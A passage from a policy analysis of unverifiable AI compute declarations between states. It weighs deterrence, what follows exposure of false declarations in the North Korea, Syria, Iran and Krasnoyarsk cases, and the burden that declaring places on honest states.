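Negotiators could forgive errors that come from a poor conversion rate and reserve the heaviest penalties for statements that are both false and misleading, such as leaving out a whole data center. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that penalties aimed at this combination can keep the sender's costs low. But a penalty for deception alone would be hard to apply between rival states. An accuser can check a declared number against the chips in a building, but proving deception requires showing what the declaring state knew and what others came to believe. Some of the deception costs in the model also come from shared goals or a wish to stay on good terms, which rivals may not have.

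In the model, penalties also increase smoothly with the size of the lie and do not depend on chance. But a state that lies in an unverifiable declaration faces a penalty only if somebody exposes the lie, which it may consider unlikely.

### A deterrence example

In an invented example, a secret cluster is worth 10 to a state, which keeps this gain even if others later discover the cluster. The state's expected loss is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss that exposure would cause.

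| What the state does | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats where no declaration exists | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Cheats and makes a false declaration | 0.25 | 50 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| The same, but exposure is less likely | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, the declaration deters the state. The chance of exposure rises a little because outsiders can compare what they find with specific claims, and an insider who knows the claims can see they are false. The penalty for exposure rises much more because the state has now broken its word as well as hidden its chips. In the third row, the same penalty does not deter the state because it expects to get away with the lie.

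The most doubtful number is the loss of 50 if the state is exposed. At a 25 percent chance of exposure, the total loss must exceed 40 to deter this state, so the lie has to more than double the original loss of 20. It will not do so if other governments would treat an undeclared cluster almost as severely without a declaration, or would do little in either case. James Schlesinger, another former defense secretary, raised this doubt at the 1997 hearing. He said governments had done almost nothing when Iraq used poison gas in plain view, and asked whether they would do more about secret production, where the evidence would be weaker. Senator John Kerry accepted that they had failed to punish Iraq, but blamed a lack of political will rather than the earlier treaty, according to the Congressional Record (1997).

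States also differ in how much they expect to gain from cheating. In the first two rows, a declaration changes the behavior only of states that would gain between 4 and 12.5. States that would gain less do not cheat even without a declaration, and states that would gain more cheat despite it. Cheney in effect argues that all the governments that matter would gain more than 12.5. If he is right, the objection defeats the case for deterrence, no matter how many less determined states tell the truth.

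Zumer and colleagues reach a related result in a model of creditors who may exaggerate what a bankrupt party owes them. To make every claimant truthful, each extra dollar of false claim must cost at least as much as the most it could bring in. For AI compute, the most profitable lie might conceal a project that its backers expect to give them a lasting lead over every rival. It is hard to think of a sanction that would deter a government that expected such a lead.

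Deterring a false declaration is also easier than deterring a secret cluster. A state that would lose 2.5 by lying can refuse to declare and go on cheating. If it faces no penalty for refusing, it still gains 6, as in the first row. The penalty, whether from lost trade in chips or the suspicion that refusal arouses, must therefore exceed 6 before the state gives up the cluster.

### What observers learn from a refusal

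Suppose 30 percent of states cheat and every state submits the same sort of declaration. Cheaters still make up 30 percent of the states that declare, so the declarations don't help anyone tell which states cheat. Now suppose a quarter of the cheaters refuse to declare because they fear the consequences of lying. Out of every 100 states, 22.5 cheaters and 70 honest states declare, so the cheaters' share of those that declare falls to 22.5 ÷ 92.5, or about 24 percent.

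This is a small improvement. Observers learn much more about the states that refuse, all of which are cheats in this example. But an honest state might also refuse, for instance to hide a weakness from an enemy. If a tenth of the honest states did so, cheats would make up about 52 percent of the states that refused and about 26 percent of those that declared.

The example also tends to undermine itself, because the more clearly a refusal marks a state as a cheat, the more reason cheats have to sign. They will refuse only if they fear being caught in a false declaration more than they fear the suspicion that follows a refusal. How much observers can learn from who signs therefore depends, as deterrence does, on the doubtful assumption that being caught in a lie would harm a state.

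For an agreement between the United States and China, the percentages would be each government's estimate of the chance that the other was cheating. A Chinese official might lower his estimate from 30 percent to 24 percent after Washington signed, but he would be unlikely to close an intelligence station because of that change.

### Whether declarations would lull other states

If governments reasoned like this official, Cheney's fear of complacency would be misplaced, because an observer who knows that every cheat will sign learns nothing from a signature and has no reason to relax. A declaration creates false reassurance only if people give it more weight than it deserves. Helms thought many Americans would. He cited a poll in which 84 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to ratify a treaty that would ban poison gas worldwide, and said he would have supported this treaty himself if it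 had actually achieved that.

A little complacency could undo the deterrence that a declaration provides. In the second row of the table, a false declaration has a 25 percent chance of exposure. If rivals believed it and cut the budgets of the analysts who look for hidden data centers, that chance might fall to 15 percent. The expected loss would then be 0.15 × 50, or 7.5, which is low enough to make cheating worthwhile again.

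Biden admitted that the warning about complacency had "considerable force". He answered it with the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American officials argued constantly during the 1980s about whether the Soviet Union was complying with it, and in his view they never let down their guard. Albright pointed to a requested increase of almost $225 million over six years to equip and train troops against chemical and biological attack.

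Biden's example is more persuasive than Albright's because it covers years when a treaty was in force. Albright's shows only what an administration would request while trying to win over doubtful senators. But Biden chose a treaty with the rival that the United States trusted least. Washington and Beijing distrust each other similarly, so an unverified declaration is unlikely to reassure either. Similarly, even a true denial from Iraq in 2002 did not reassure the governments that already suspected it.

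The danger is greater when readers already have some trust in the state, or when inspectors have confirmed part of its declaration. After inspectors confirmed the mustard agent that Libya declared in 2004, for example, the rest of its declaration may have seemed more believable than it deserved. Similarly, if a state truthfully declares three data centers, readers could be more likely to believe its false claim that there is no fourth.

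The senators who negotiated over the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to limit this risk. One of the 28 conditions Helms and Biden agreed on required the Defense Secretary to keep American forces able to operate despite foreign chemical weapons, and another required an annual report on compliance. A government that receives compute declarations could similarly protect the budget of the agency that looks for hidden clusters and require it to report each year which entries nobody has checked.

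### When the objection succeeds

Whether a cheater can lie safely depends mainly on who has evidence against the lie. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) distinguishes between lies that other parties can refute, lies that only the liar can refute, and lies that nobody can refute. In its example, a developer wants the government to believe that a project poses little threat to the environment, and only the developer has the evidence that the threat is greater.

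A state that makes its own chips may, like a developer, control all the records that could expose a lie, because the factory's records are its own. If it buys chips abroad, a dealer or a foreign customs office also has records, so others can refute a lie about them. Nobody can refute a false claim about what a cluster computed if no record of the work exists.

Banerjee and colleagues design a system of fines that gets truthful answers from parties who would rather lie. It requires an authority that can collect the fines, and parties who all know the truth even though the authority does not. Rival governments meet neither condition, but they could still require each state to keep purchase records and serial numbers and produce them on request, and treat a refusal or a gap in the records as a breach. A state could forge its records, but the forgeries would have to match its suppliers' records.

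The objection is strongest against a state that built its chips at home before the agreement, runs them with a small and loyal staff, and expects a decisive advantage within months. That state loses almost nothing by signing, so its signature should not reassure anyone. The objection is much weaker against a state that would have to buy tens of thousands of foreign chips, employ hundreds of people for several years, and keep trading with governments that have committed in advance to punishing a false declaration. Such a state might still lie, but it would have to weigh a modest gain against a risk it did not fully control.

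## What happened after false declarations were exposed

In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were arguing about how to catch secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they had paid too little attention to what they would do after catching one. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that even a high chance of detection will not stop a state "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

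Defenders of unverifiable compute declarations face the same question, because their argument depends on exposure changing what other governments do.

### Why Iklé expected weak reactions

Iklé doubted that world opinion would trouble a violator for long, because "memory is so short". He also thought the injured state might hold back, since its long-term policies would matter more to it than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded. He expected political and economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and to achieve little without military measures behind them.

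Some military responses to a violation, such as resuming nuclear tests, only return the injured state to the position it would have held without an agreement. Iklé thought such responses would deter few cheats, because one who was caught would be no worse off than if nobody had signed, and one who escaped detection would gain an advantage.

Punitive measures go further by leaving the violator worse off than before it cheated, for instance through a lasting military build-up against it. They deter better, but the injured state must make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice": it has to spend more on defense and risk an arms race. He had examined the same range of reactions a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND memorandum.

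Exposing a false declaration makes it harder for the violator to discourage a reaction by pleading ignorance or a misunderstanding. But responding is still a burden for the injured state, and the violator can withstand sanctions as well as it could before. North Korea, Syria and Iran are each test cases for how much it helps to prove a declaration false.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its agreement to accept IAEA inspections took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it submitted an initial report listing its nuclear material and facilities. It said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. The American nuclear analyst David Albright puts the declared amount at roughly 100 grams, far too little for a bomb.

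Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the radioactive waste left over from separating it. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one operation should match each other and the reactor's history. By July 1992 it was becoming clear that they did not. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published. He said there had to be two more gloves somewhere, meaning undeclared plutonium and undeclared waste.

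The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The inspectors therefore looked for the waste from separation. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix explained that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste.

Satellite pictures from another government drew attention to two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and taken it for a single-story military storage building, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. The other looked like a waste storage site, which North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs.

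In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites, a power it had never used against an undeclared location. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that supervises the agency, found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

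According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the Board found North Korea in non-compliance because the country had denied inspectors access to information and places. The Board did not rule that the initial report was false. It separately found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The false declaration gave inspectors a reason to ask for access, and North Korea's refusal was a violation that nobody could dispute.

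In *Resolution 825*, adopted on 11 May 1993, the Security Council called on North Korea to honor its obligations but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June and let inspectors do limited work. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. The IAEA cut off technical assistance other than medical aid, and three days later North Korea left the agency.

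The United States and North Korea then reached a deal, the Agreed Framework, in October 1994. The United States would arrange for two modern power reactors, and North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and the plant where it separated plutonium. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, considered sanctions instrumental in persuading North Korea's leaders.

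The deal left the false declaration uncorrected. North Korea had to comply fully only before it received key parts for the new reactors, and by 2002 the delivery date for those parts had slipped to mid-2005. That October the United States said North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment program. The freeze ended in December, when North Korea disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency was never able to verify the 1992 report.

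North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in April that the country was thought to have a few dozen warheads (Euronews, 2026). In August his agency reported that a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) (ExchangeMonitor, 2026).

The exposure of North Korea's false declaration led to a freeze on plutonium production at Yongbyon that lasted about eight years. But North Korea bargained its way out of explaining the lie and later built the weapons that the inspections were supposed to prevent.

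### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, about three weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Bashar al-Assad's government hoped that joining would ward off Western airstrikes, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed in 2014 and then destroyed.

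Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was useful even though it was false. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, has never been able to confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that the OPCW has raised 26 problems with it since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 may involve large quantities of undeclared chemical agents and munitions.

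Assad's government amended the declaration repeatedly. Each time, it conceded that the previous version had been incomplete, but it could present the amendment as a clarification. States could use the same tactic under a compute agreement that gives them time to correct mistakes. A state that had hidden five data centers could wait until others found one, add it to the list, and keep quiet about the other four. The agreement could prevent some of this by excusing only corrections that a state makes before anyone presents it with evidence.

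The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, in response to the use of chemical weapons, not to gaps in Syria's declaration. The convention's members did not impose a formal penalty until 21 April 2021, when they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. By then the OPCW had concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine, and Syria had failed to meet the demands that followed. Governments would probably have reacted in much the same way if Syria had never declared anything.

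Much of the hidden program came to light only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors to see more. By March 2026 the OPCW suspected more than 100 sites in addition to the 26 declared, according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria's Chemical-Weapons Programme*. In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some rockets of the type used in the Ghouta attack. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "momentous discovery".

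The new government corrected the declaration in June by adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the concealed munitions. Syria got its rights back on 9 July, according to its foreign minister in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August inspectors confirmed that 42 of the bombs, none of which contained chemical agent, had been destroyed. The search continues, and on 24 November the OPCW's director, Sabrina Dallafior, said a team had identified more suspected weapons equipment earlier that month (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

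The political dispute continued despite the physical evidence. At the Security Council meeting described in the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*, Britain called the finds further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. China wanted the Council to close the matter quickly. Russia, Assad's former ally, told the OPCW's supporters to "cool their ardour". In September, its ambassador was still expressing "reasonable doubts" about findings against the former government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

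Premise 5 requires evidence that persuades governments other than the one that found it, and Russia's position shows that such evidence can be hard to get. Inspectors had found the munitions in Syria with the Syrian government's help, but Russia, Syria's ally, still did not accept what they implied. Evidence of a secret data center would usually leave more room for doubt, because the declaring state could dispute who owned the chips and when they arrived.

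### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

An agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, requires Iran to declare all its nuclear material. In September 2018, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly accused Iran of storing such material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Samples the IAEA took there in 2019 contained particles of processed uranium. Inspectors later found uranium at other undeclared places, and the IAEA linked it mostly to work Iran had done in the early 2000s.

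The agency spent six years pressing Iran for explanations and did not find its answers credible. On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Like the finding against North Korea, this one relied largely on a failure to cooperate, in this case over undeclared material and activities at several locations.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites. Iran's foreign ministry claimed that the Board's resolution had given Israel its final pretext. Grossi replied that his agency had reported no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon, and that its report could not be a basis for military action.

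The vote cannot have led Israel to start planning the attack, which took months to prepare. Netanyahu said he had ordered the preparations in November 2024. The timing may also have had another explanation, since the 60-day period that President Trump had set for nuclear talks had just run out. The finding may still have given Israel diplomatic cover or influenced its choice of day, but that is hard for anyone outside the Israeli government to establish.

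The most alarming fact about Iran's program was its stockpile of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors knew about because Iran had declared it and let them measure it. Earlier that month, Grossi had voiced alarm at Iran's rapid accumulation of more than 400 kilograms, according to UN News (2025). Israel would have had its main stated reason for attacking even if inspectors had never found the old uranium particles.

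Other governments then knew less about Iran's program than before. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. UN sanctions returned in September under a provision that was linked to the 2015 nuclear deal and separate from the Board's finding. By November inspectors were back at many of the facilities the attacks had not hit, but the IAEA (2025) said it needed more engagement from Iran to restore full inspections.

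In another resolution, adopted on 20 November 2025, the Board asked for regular reports on things inspectors had once measured routinely, including Iran's centrifuge inventory (IAEA, 2026). The agency was still reporting to the Board in June 2026 and sent the same report to the Security Council, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

### What the declarations contributed

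| | North Korea | Syria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state declared | One small separation of plutonium | 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | All its nuclear material |
| What contradicted it | Laboratory analysis of samples | Gaps that inspectors noticed, then munitions | Uranium particles at undeclared places |
| How long it took | 2 months to the first doubts, 11 to a ruling | About a year to the first doubts, over 12 to the main finds | Over a decade to the first samples, 6 more years to a ruling |
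| Who ruled | IAEA Board | OPCW member states | IAEA Board |
| What followed | A freeze for 8 years, then nuclear weapons | Suspension of rights, then correction by a new government | Military strikes and fewer inspections |

Exposing a false declaration could lead to a formal finding against the state, a wider coalition against it, or a return to compliance. The declarations helped most with formal findings. North Korea claimed that it had separated plutonium only once, and laboratory tests of samples contradicted this. If it had declared nothing about its past operations, the same samples would have shown only that it had plutonium.

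The findings against North Korea and Iran depended partly on their duty to cooperate with inspectors. A state that makes an unverifiable compute declaration has no such duty, so its accusers would have to prove that the declaration was false. The IAEA's Board did not formally prove this about North Korea's or Iran's declarations.

The declarations did less to build coalitions. North Korea's is the best example of one that did help. In a closed session, experts showed Board members the satellite pictures and the mismatched figures, so governments could judge the evidence for themselves instead of relying on an American assurance. The Board then adopted its resolutions of February and March 1993 without a vote.

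Roberts explains that agreement is often narrower because a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbors and rivals. He found that Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and that East Asian governments had shown little interest in restoring Iraq's. Many of America's friends also distrusted its evidence after earlier accusations had failed to convince them. Roberts adds, however, that arguing about evidence was more convenient for them than joining in sanctions.

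Exposure alone did not restore compliance in any of the three cases. Libya and Syria corrected their declarations fully enough to satisfy other governments only after their rulers, Gaddafi and Assad, fell. North Korea never corrected its declaration.

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they make the record look worse than it is. Blix told the Security Council in 1993 that states make many errors in their nuclear reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up. Such corrections seldom make the news, and a compute agreement would probably produce many of them. But they do not show that exposure would change the behavior of a state that had lied.

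### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Koch, Scheber and Guthe studied four exposed violations in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) and found that only one ended peacefully. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed missile-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outward. The Soviet Union said this one was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

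Of these cases, the Krasnoyarsk radar case most resembles a dispute over compute between the United States and China, because the Soviet Union was a superpower that nobody could easily coerce and had given a false account of a large installation that satellites could see. The Reagan and first Bush administrations consistently demanded the radar's removal for more than six years.

Koch and colleagues think violators most likely get their way because they usually care more about cheating than other states care about stopping them. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il believed their regimes were at stake, while several governments on the Security Council wanted to resume normal trade with Iraq. The United States was at least as determined as the Soviet Union over Krasnoyarsk, and it stayed determined for longer. Koch and colleagues admit that the Soviet Union might have held out if Mikhail Gorbachev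 had not come to power.

It also helped that the treaty had only two parties. America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious violation, and Koch and colleagues think the allies would have dropped the demand if they had shared in the decision. The case suggests that a determined accuser can get results without a coalition or a formal ruling. But one success is weak evidence that two-party agreements work better, particularly since this one depended on a change of leadership.

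Waiting six years for a radar to be dismantled was tolerable because an unfinished radar, unlike a hidden compute cluster, could do little in the meantime.

### Who would rule on a compute declaration

No international body has the authority to rule that a compute declaration is false. Such a body would need a procedure like the one in the IAEA's statute. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. No state has a veto on the Board, so it was able to rule against North Korea and Iran even though some members disagreed.

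If the United States and China made an agreement between themselves, they might not need an outside ruling, because each would judge the other's declaration and decide how to react, as the United States did over Krasnoyarsk. A ruling would matter more to other countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Their governments would have to explain to those companies why they should lose a customer, and they could defend a neutral body's finding more easily than a request from Washington or Beijing.

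A new body would also need a violation that it could prove. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator may refuse to cooperate with verification. An agreement could define that refusal as a violation, and other parties could presume that the state was hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Negotiators could borrow this idea without setting up a full inspection system. Suppose Arvenia had to answer specific questions about its declaration and, if the body found the evidence strong enough, open one named building within 30 days. If a defector gave strong enough evidence of a cluster in a disused factory, Arvenia would have to let inspectors in or commit a breach that anyone could see. States with military secrets would resist even this limited access, as North Korea did.

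### How other states could respond to a proven falsehood

Other governments could first demand a corrected declaration and access to the undeclared site. This is easy to do, and it might be enough if a ministry or company had hidden the chips from its own government. A government that had lied on purpose could admit only what others had already found, as Assad's did.

They could also stop observing their own limits and build more. In Iklé's terms this would be a restorative measure, but with AI compute it might restore little. Suppose Arvenia hides 100,000 H100-equivalents for two years before anyone finds them. Its rivals then order the same number, which take 18 months to arrive and install. By then Arvenia has used its hidden chips for three and a half years, giving it a lead of 350,000 H100-equivalent-years of computing. Its rivals would not reduce that lead by matching its hardware from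 then on.

The rivals would need another 175,000 H100-equivalents, or 275,000 in all, to make up the difference within two more years. At about $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' estimate for 2025, all 275,000 would cost roughly $8.6 billion before buildings and power. The leading AI powers could afford that, but giving up the limit would be a greater loss, since they would be racing to build the systems they had agreed to restrain. They would catch up only if Arvenia did not expand again.

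Cutting off Arvenia's supply of chips would punish it without requiring others to race. A cutoff would do less harm to a state that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does. It would be hard even to attempt against the United States, because the leading chip designers are American and Taiwan depends on American support for its defense.

A state far ahead in AI would be even harder to penalize. Other countries might rely on its models to run their businesses and hospitals, and could lose access if they joined in sanctions. Its lead might also give it military or cyber capabilities that made confrontation dangerous. The main accusers of North Korea, Syria and Iran struggled to change those states' behavior despite being much stronger. The Soviet Union was a strong state and did back down over Krasnoyarsk, but it had little to lose by giving up one radar.

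Hardware built for verification could also be used to punish a violator, for instance by disabling chips remotely. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. The accused state could block the penalty if it were one of those parties, and would have good reason to refuse to install such chips if it were not. The hardware would also have no effect on a hidden cluster that did not contain it.

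Governments could instead offer the violator a deal. The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium production, and a similar deal might bring a hidden cluster under monitoring in return for chips or access to advanced models. This risks showing other states that lying is rewarded. Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring a full corrected declaration before delivering anything of value. The Agreed Framework put off such a declaration for years.

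Koch and colleagues advise governments to decide, before an agreement begins, which violations are most likely and how they would respond. They acknowledge that a government may want to keep such preparations secret, but think that revealing them to a potential violator would help deter it. For example, the United States could announce that it would suspend chip exports to any state found with an undeclared cluster above a stated size. It would then have to follow through if it found one, and American chip companies would have a strong reason to lobby against the suspension.

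## The objection that honest states carry the cost

Sceptics argue that a duty to make unverifiable declarations of AI compute would burden honest states more than cheats. Honest states would have to count their chips, tell rivals where the chips are, and answer for their mistakes, while a state that lies could leave out the sites it most wants to protect.

### Who would pay

An honest declaration has four kinds of cost, and different people would bear them.

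| Burden | Who would pay | What a lying state could avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative work | Chip owners, and the ministry that collects their reports | Some of it, though invented figures must still fit sales records |
| Loss of commercial secrets | AI companies and data center owners | The loss of secrets about any site it omits |
| Military exposure | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | The exposure of any site it omits |
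| Accusations over honest mistakes | The government, and the company that made the mistake | Nothing: it risks accusations over its lies as well |

The amount of administrative work depends heavily on the reporting threshold. If it were 16 H100-equivalents, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, a university department with half a million dollars of hardware would have to report alongside the largest cloud companies. The biggest owners probably already know where their chips are, since each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The government would have more trouble finding the small owners.

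An open society with private data centers would probably have more of this work to do than a closed one. A ministry that runs the data centers can order their managers to report. Where private companies own them, the legislature must first pass a law requiring the companies to report, and officials must then press any that are reluctant.

An open society would also face more accusations, because its errors would be easier to find through journalists, planning records and employees who are free to talk. But its declarations would give away fewer secrets, because rivals already know a lot about its data centers from what companies tell investors and from the permits local governments publish. A closed state would reveal more new information by declaring honestly. It could also lie with less fear of exposure, so it might choose to lie rather than reveal that information.

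### The biological inspections that the United States refused

In 2001, American officials argued in detail that honest states would bear the burden of a biological weapons agreement. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had spent six and a half years negotiating a verification protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to declared sites. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that his government could not support the draft, even with changes. According to the Arms Control Association, he did not endorse further negotiations either.

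His speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), began with the difficulty of compiling a list. Thousands of American facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, were potentially relevant to the treaty, and their number and locations kept changing. He had "no hope" that any inventory would be accurate, up to date and lastingly complete. Chemical weapons were easier, he explained, because only a limited number of plants, with recognizable equipment, could make their main ingredients economically. Finding such a plant missing from a state's list was itself grounds for suspicion. But almost any sizable biological facility could switch to weapons work, so finding an undeclared one would prove much less.

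Mahley also described what honest members would lose. A factory's total capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and an ordinary arrangement of equipment can show a competitor how to produce more efficiently. The United States had described a larger biodefense program than any other participant, so it had the most military secrets at stake. If the duty to declare such programs covered everything, it would expose too much, but a narrower duty would let a cheat hide its work in facilities that it did not have to list.

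Mahley also worried about false accusations. The draft let facilities limit what visitors saw, but a company that did so might seem to be hiding something, and a hostile government or a competitor could exploit that. The company could clear its name only by giving up secrets, perhaps after it had already lost business. And most of the visits would take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons.

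How well these reasons apply to compute depends on what states have to declare. Large AI data centers are more like chemical plants than laboratories, because they are few and recognizable. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Clusters of a few dozen chips are more like laboratories, because they fit in an ordinary office and can be moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns against requiring states to declare every data center above about 5 megawatts. That rule would cover buildings that run classified government networks, and most of the sites covered would have no AI chips, so a duty to declare chips would be narrower.

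An unverifiable declaration would spare an honest state the risks of inspection visits. But if the state were accused of lying, it would have no inspectors to clear it unless it invited some.

Concern about export controls was also an obstacle in 2001, along with secrecy. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) lists the danger to international export controls alongside the dangers to biodefense and commercial information. Mahley complained that some governments wanted to end these controls for members of the protocol. China might similarly ask the United States to lift its limits on chip sales in return for a declaration.

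### What the yearly biological reports have achieved

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange some unverified information. A review conference decided in 1986 that members should exchange yearly reports, and the first arrived in 1987. The reports now cover high-security laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. Governments disagree about whether they are obliged to send them.

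A record 113 governments reported in 2024. By mid-August 2025 another 102 reports had arrived, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier, according to the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025), an automatic transcript of a Geneva meeting. The treaty had 189 members by then (CBW Events, 2025), so the record was about 60 percent of them. Until 2021, no more than half had reported in any year. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

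Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, for *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). They conclude that the reports "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence that members are obeying the treaty. The experts thought governments were unlikely to include anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. They also described innocent errors, which can arise when officials disagree about what counts as biodefense, translate a term differently or make a mistake. The treaty has no formal procedure for following up on a report, so readers struggle to tell an innocent omission from a deliberate one.

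Few officials read the reports anyway. In a survey of about 60 of the treaty's national contacts, only 7 percent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 59 percent said they never or hardly ever did. Only 31 of the 104 reports for 2023 were public, so people outside government can't read most of them.

Shearer and colleagues found the clearest benefits among the governments that reported. By compiling the information, these governments learned which laboratories they had, whom to contact at each one, and where national rules had gaps. The first report took much more work than later ones, which could start from the previous year's text. In the United Nations survey, a third of the officials said they spent more than two weeks on a report. Many countries had given these officials no legal power to demand information from other national bodies. A government could likewise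 lack the power to demand information from private data centers.

The biological reports are a poor test of whether a false declaration can count as a breach, because a government that sends a false report violates no legally binding duty to report accurately. Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's support unit, told the Geneva meeting that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

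These reports are better evidence about the burden on honest states. Sixty-three governments have reported in each of the last six years, so the work seems bearable, but CBW Events suggests that uncertainty about what the reports achieve may deter other governments. If the United States and China exchanged compute declarations, each would at least have a strong reason to study the other's.

### What a declaration would tell an enemy

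The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency trades off against security. As Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, a state must see enough of its rival to judge whether it is complying, but what the state sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when states can learn little without each other's cooperation, and when forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building.

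An agreement is possible only if some level of disclosure satisfies one side and is tolerable to the other. Suppose Arvenia's rivals will accept a limit on compute only if they know where at least 90 percent of its chips are. The two sides can agree if Arvenia's generals are willing to reveal the sites that hold 95 percent of the chips, but they can't if the generals will reveal only the sites that hold 75 percent because the rest are on military bases. This is true even if Arvenia intends to obey the limit.

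Harack and colleagues apply this trade-off to AI. They expect it to be severe when the information is sensitive, when a check reveals more than it needs to, and when other states could not otherwise have learned the same facts. A declaration does not harm a state's security if foreign intelligence services already know everything in it. Many businesses may not mind others knowing where their chips are, but an army that sees its chips as crucial to its power will, because an enemy could use their locations to plan a cyberattack.

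An unverifiable declaration is a particularly bad deal for an honest state, which reveals its true sites and may gain little trust in return. To be reassured, a rival would need to know that the list is complete, and it cannot check that. But a rival looking for targets can use even an incomplete list, as long as the listed sites are real, which it can check by satellite.

Baker and colleagues think this danger is manageable. They regard data on ownership as less sensitive than data on use, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar risk of attack. A state could reduce the risk to its data centers by shielding them and deterring attacks.

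The nuclear precedent extends beyond the superpowers. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA. He also describes how, under the New START treaty, the host could put a soft cover over the opened front of a missile so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their technical features.

These examples show that hostile governments can tolerate substantial disclosure. But the nuclear powers got inspections in return, which the parties to an unverifiable declaration would not. They may also have revealed less than it seems, because missile silos, as Daley explains, are large, fixed and fairly easy to observe from outside. By the same reasoning, a state would lose little by declaring its largest commercial data centers and much more by including small clusters at its intelligence agencies.

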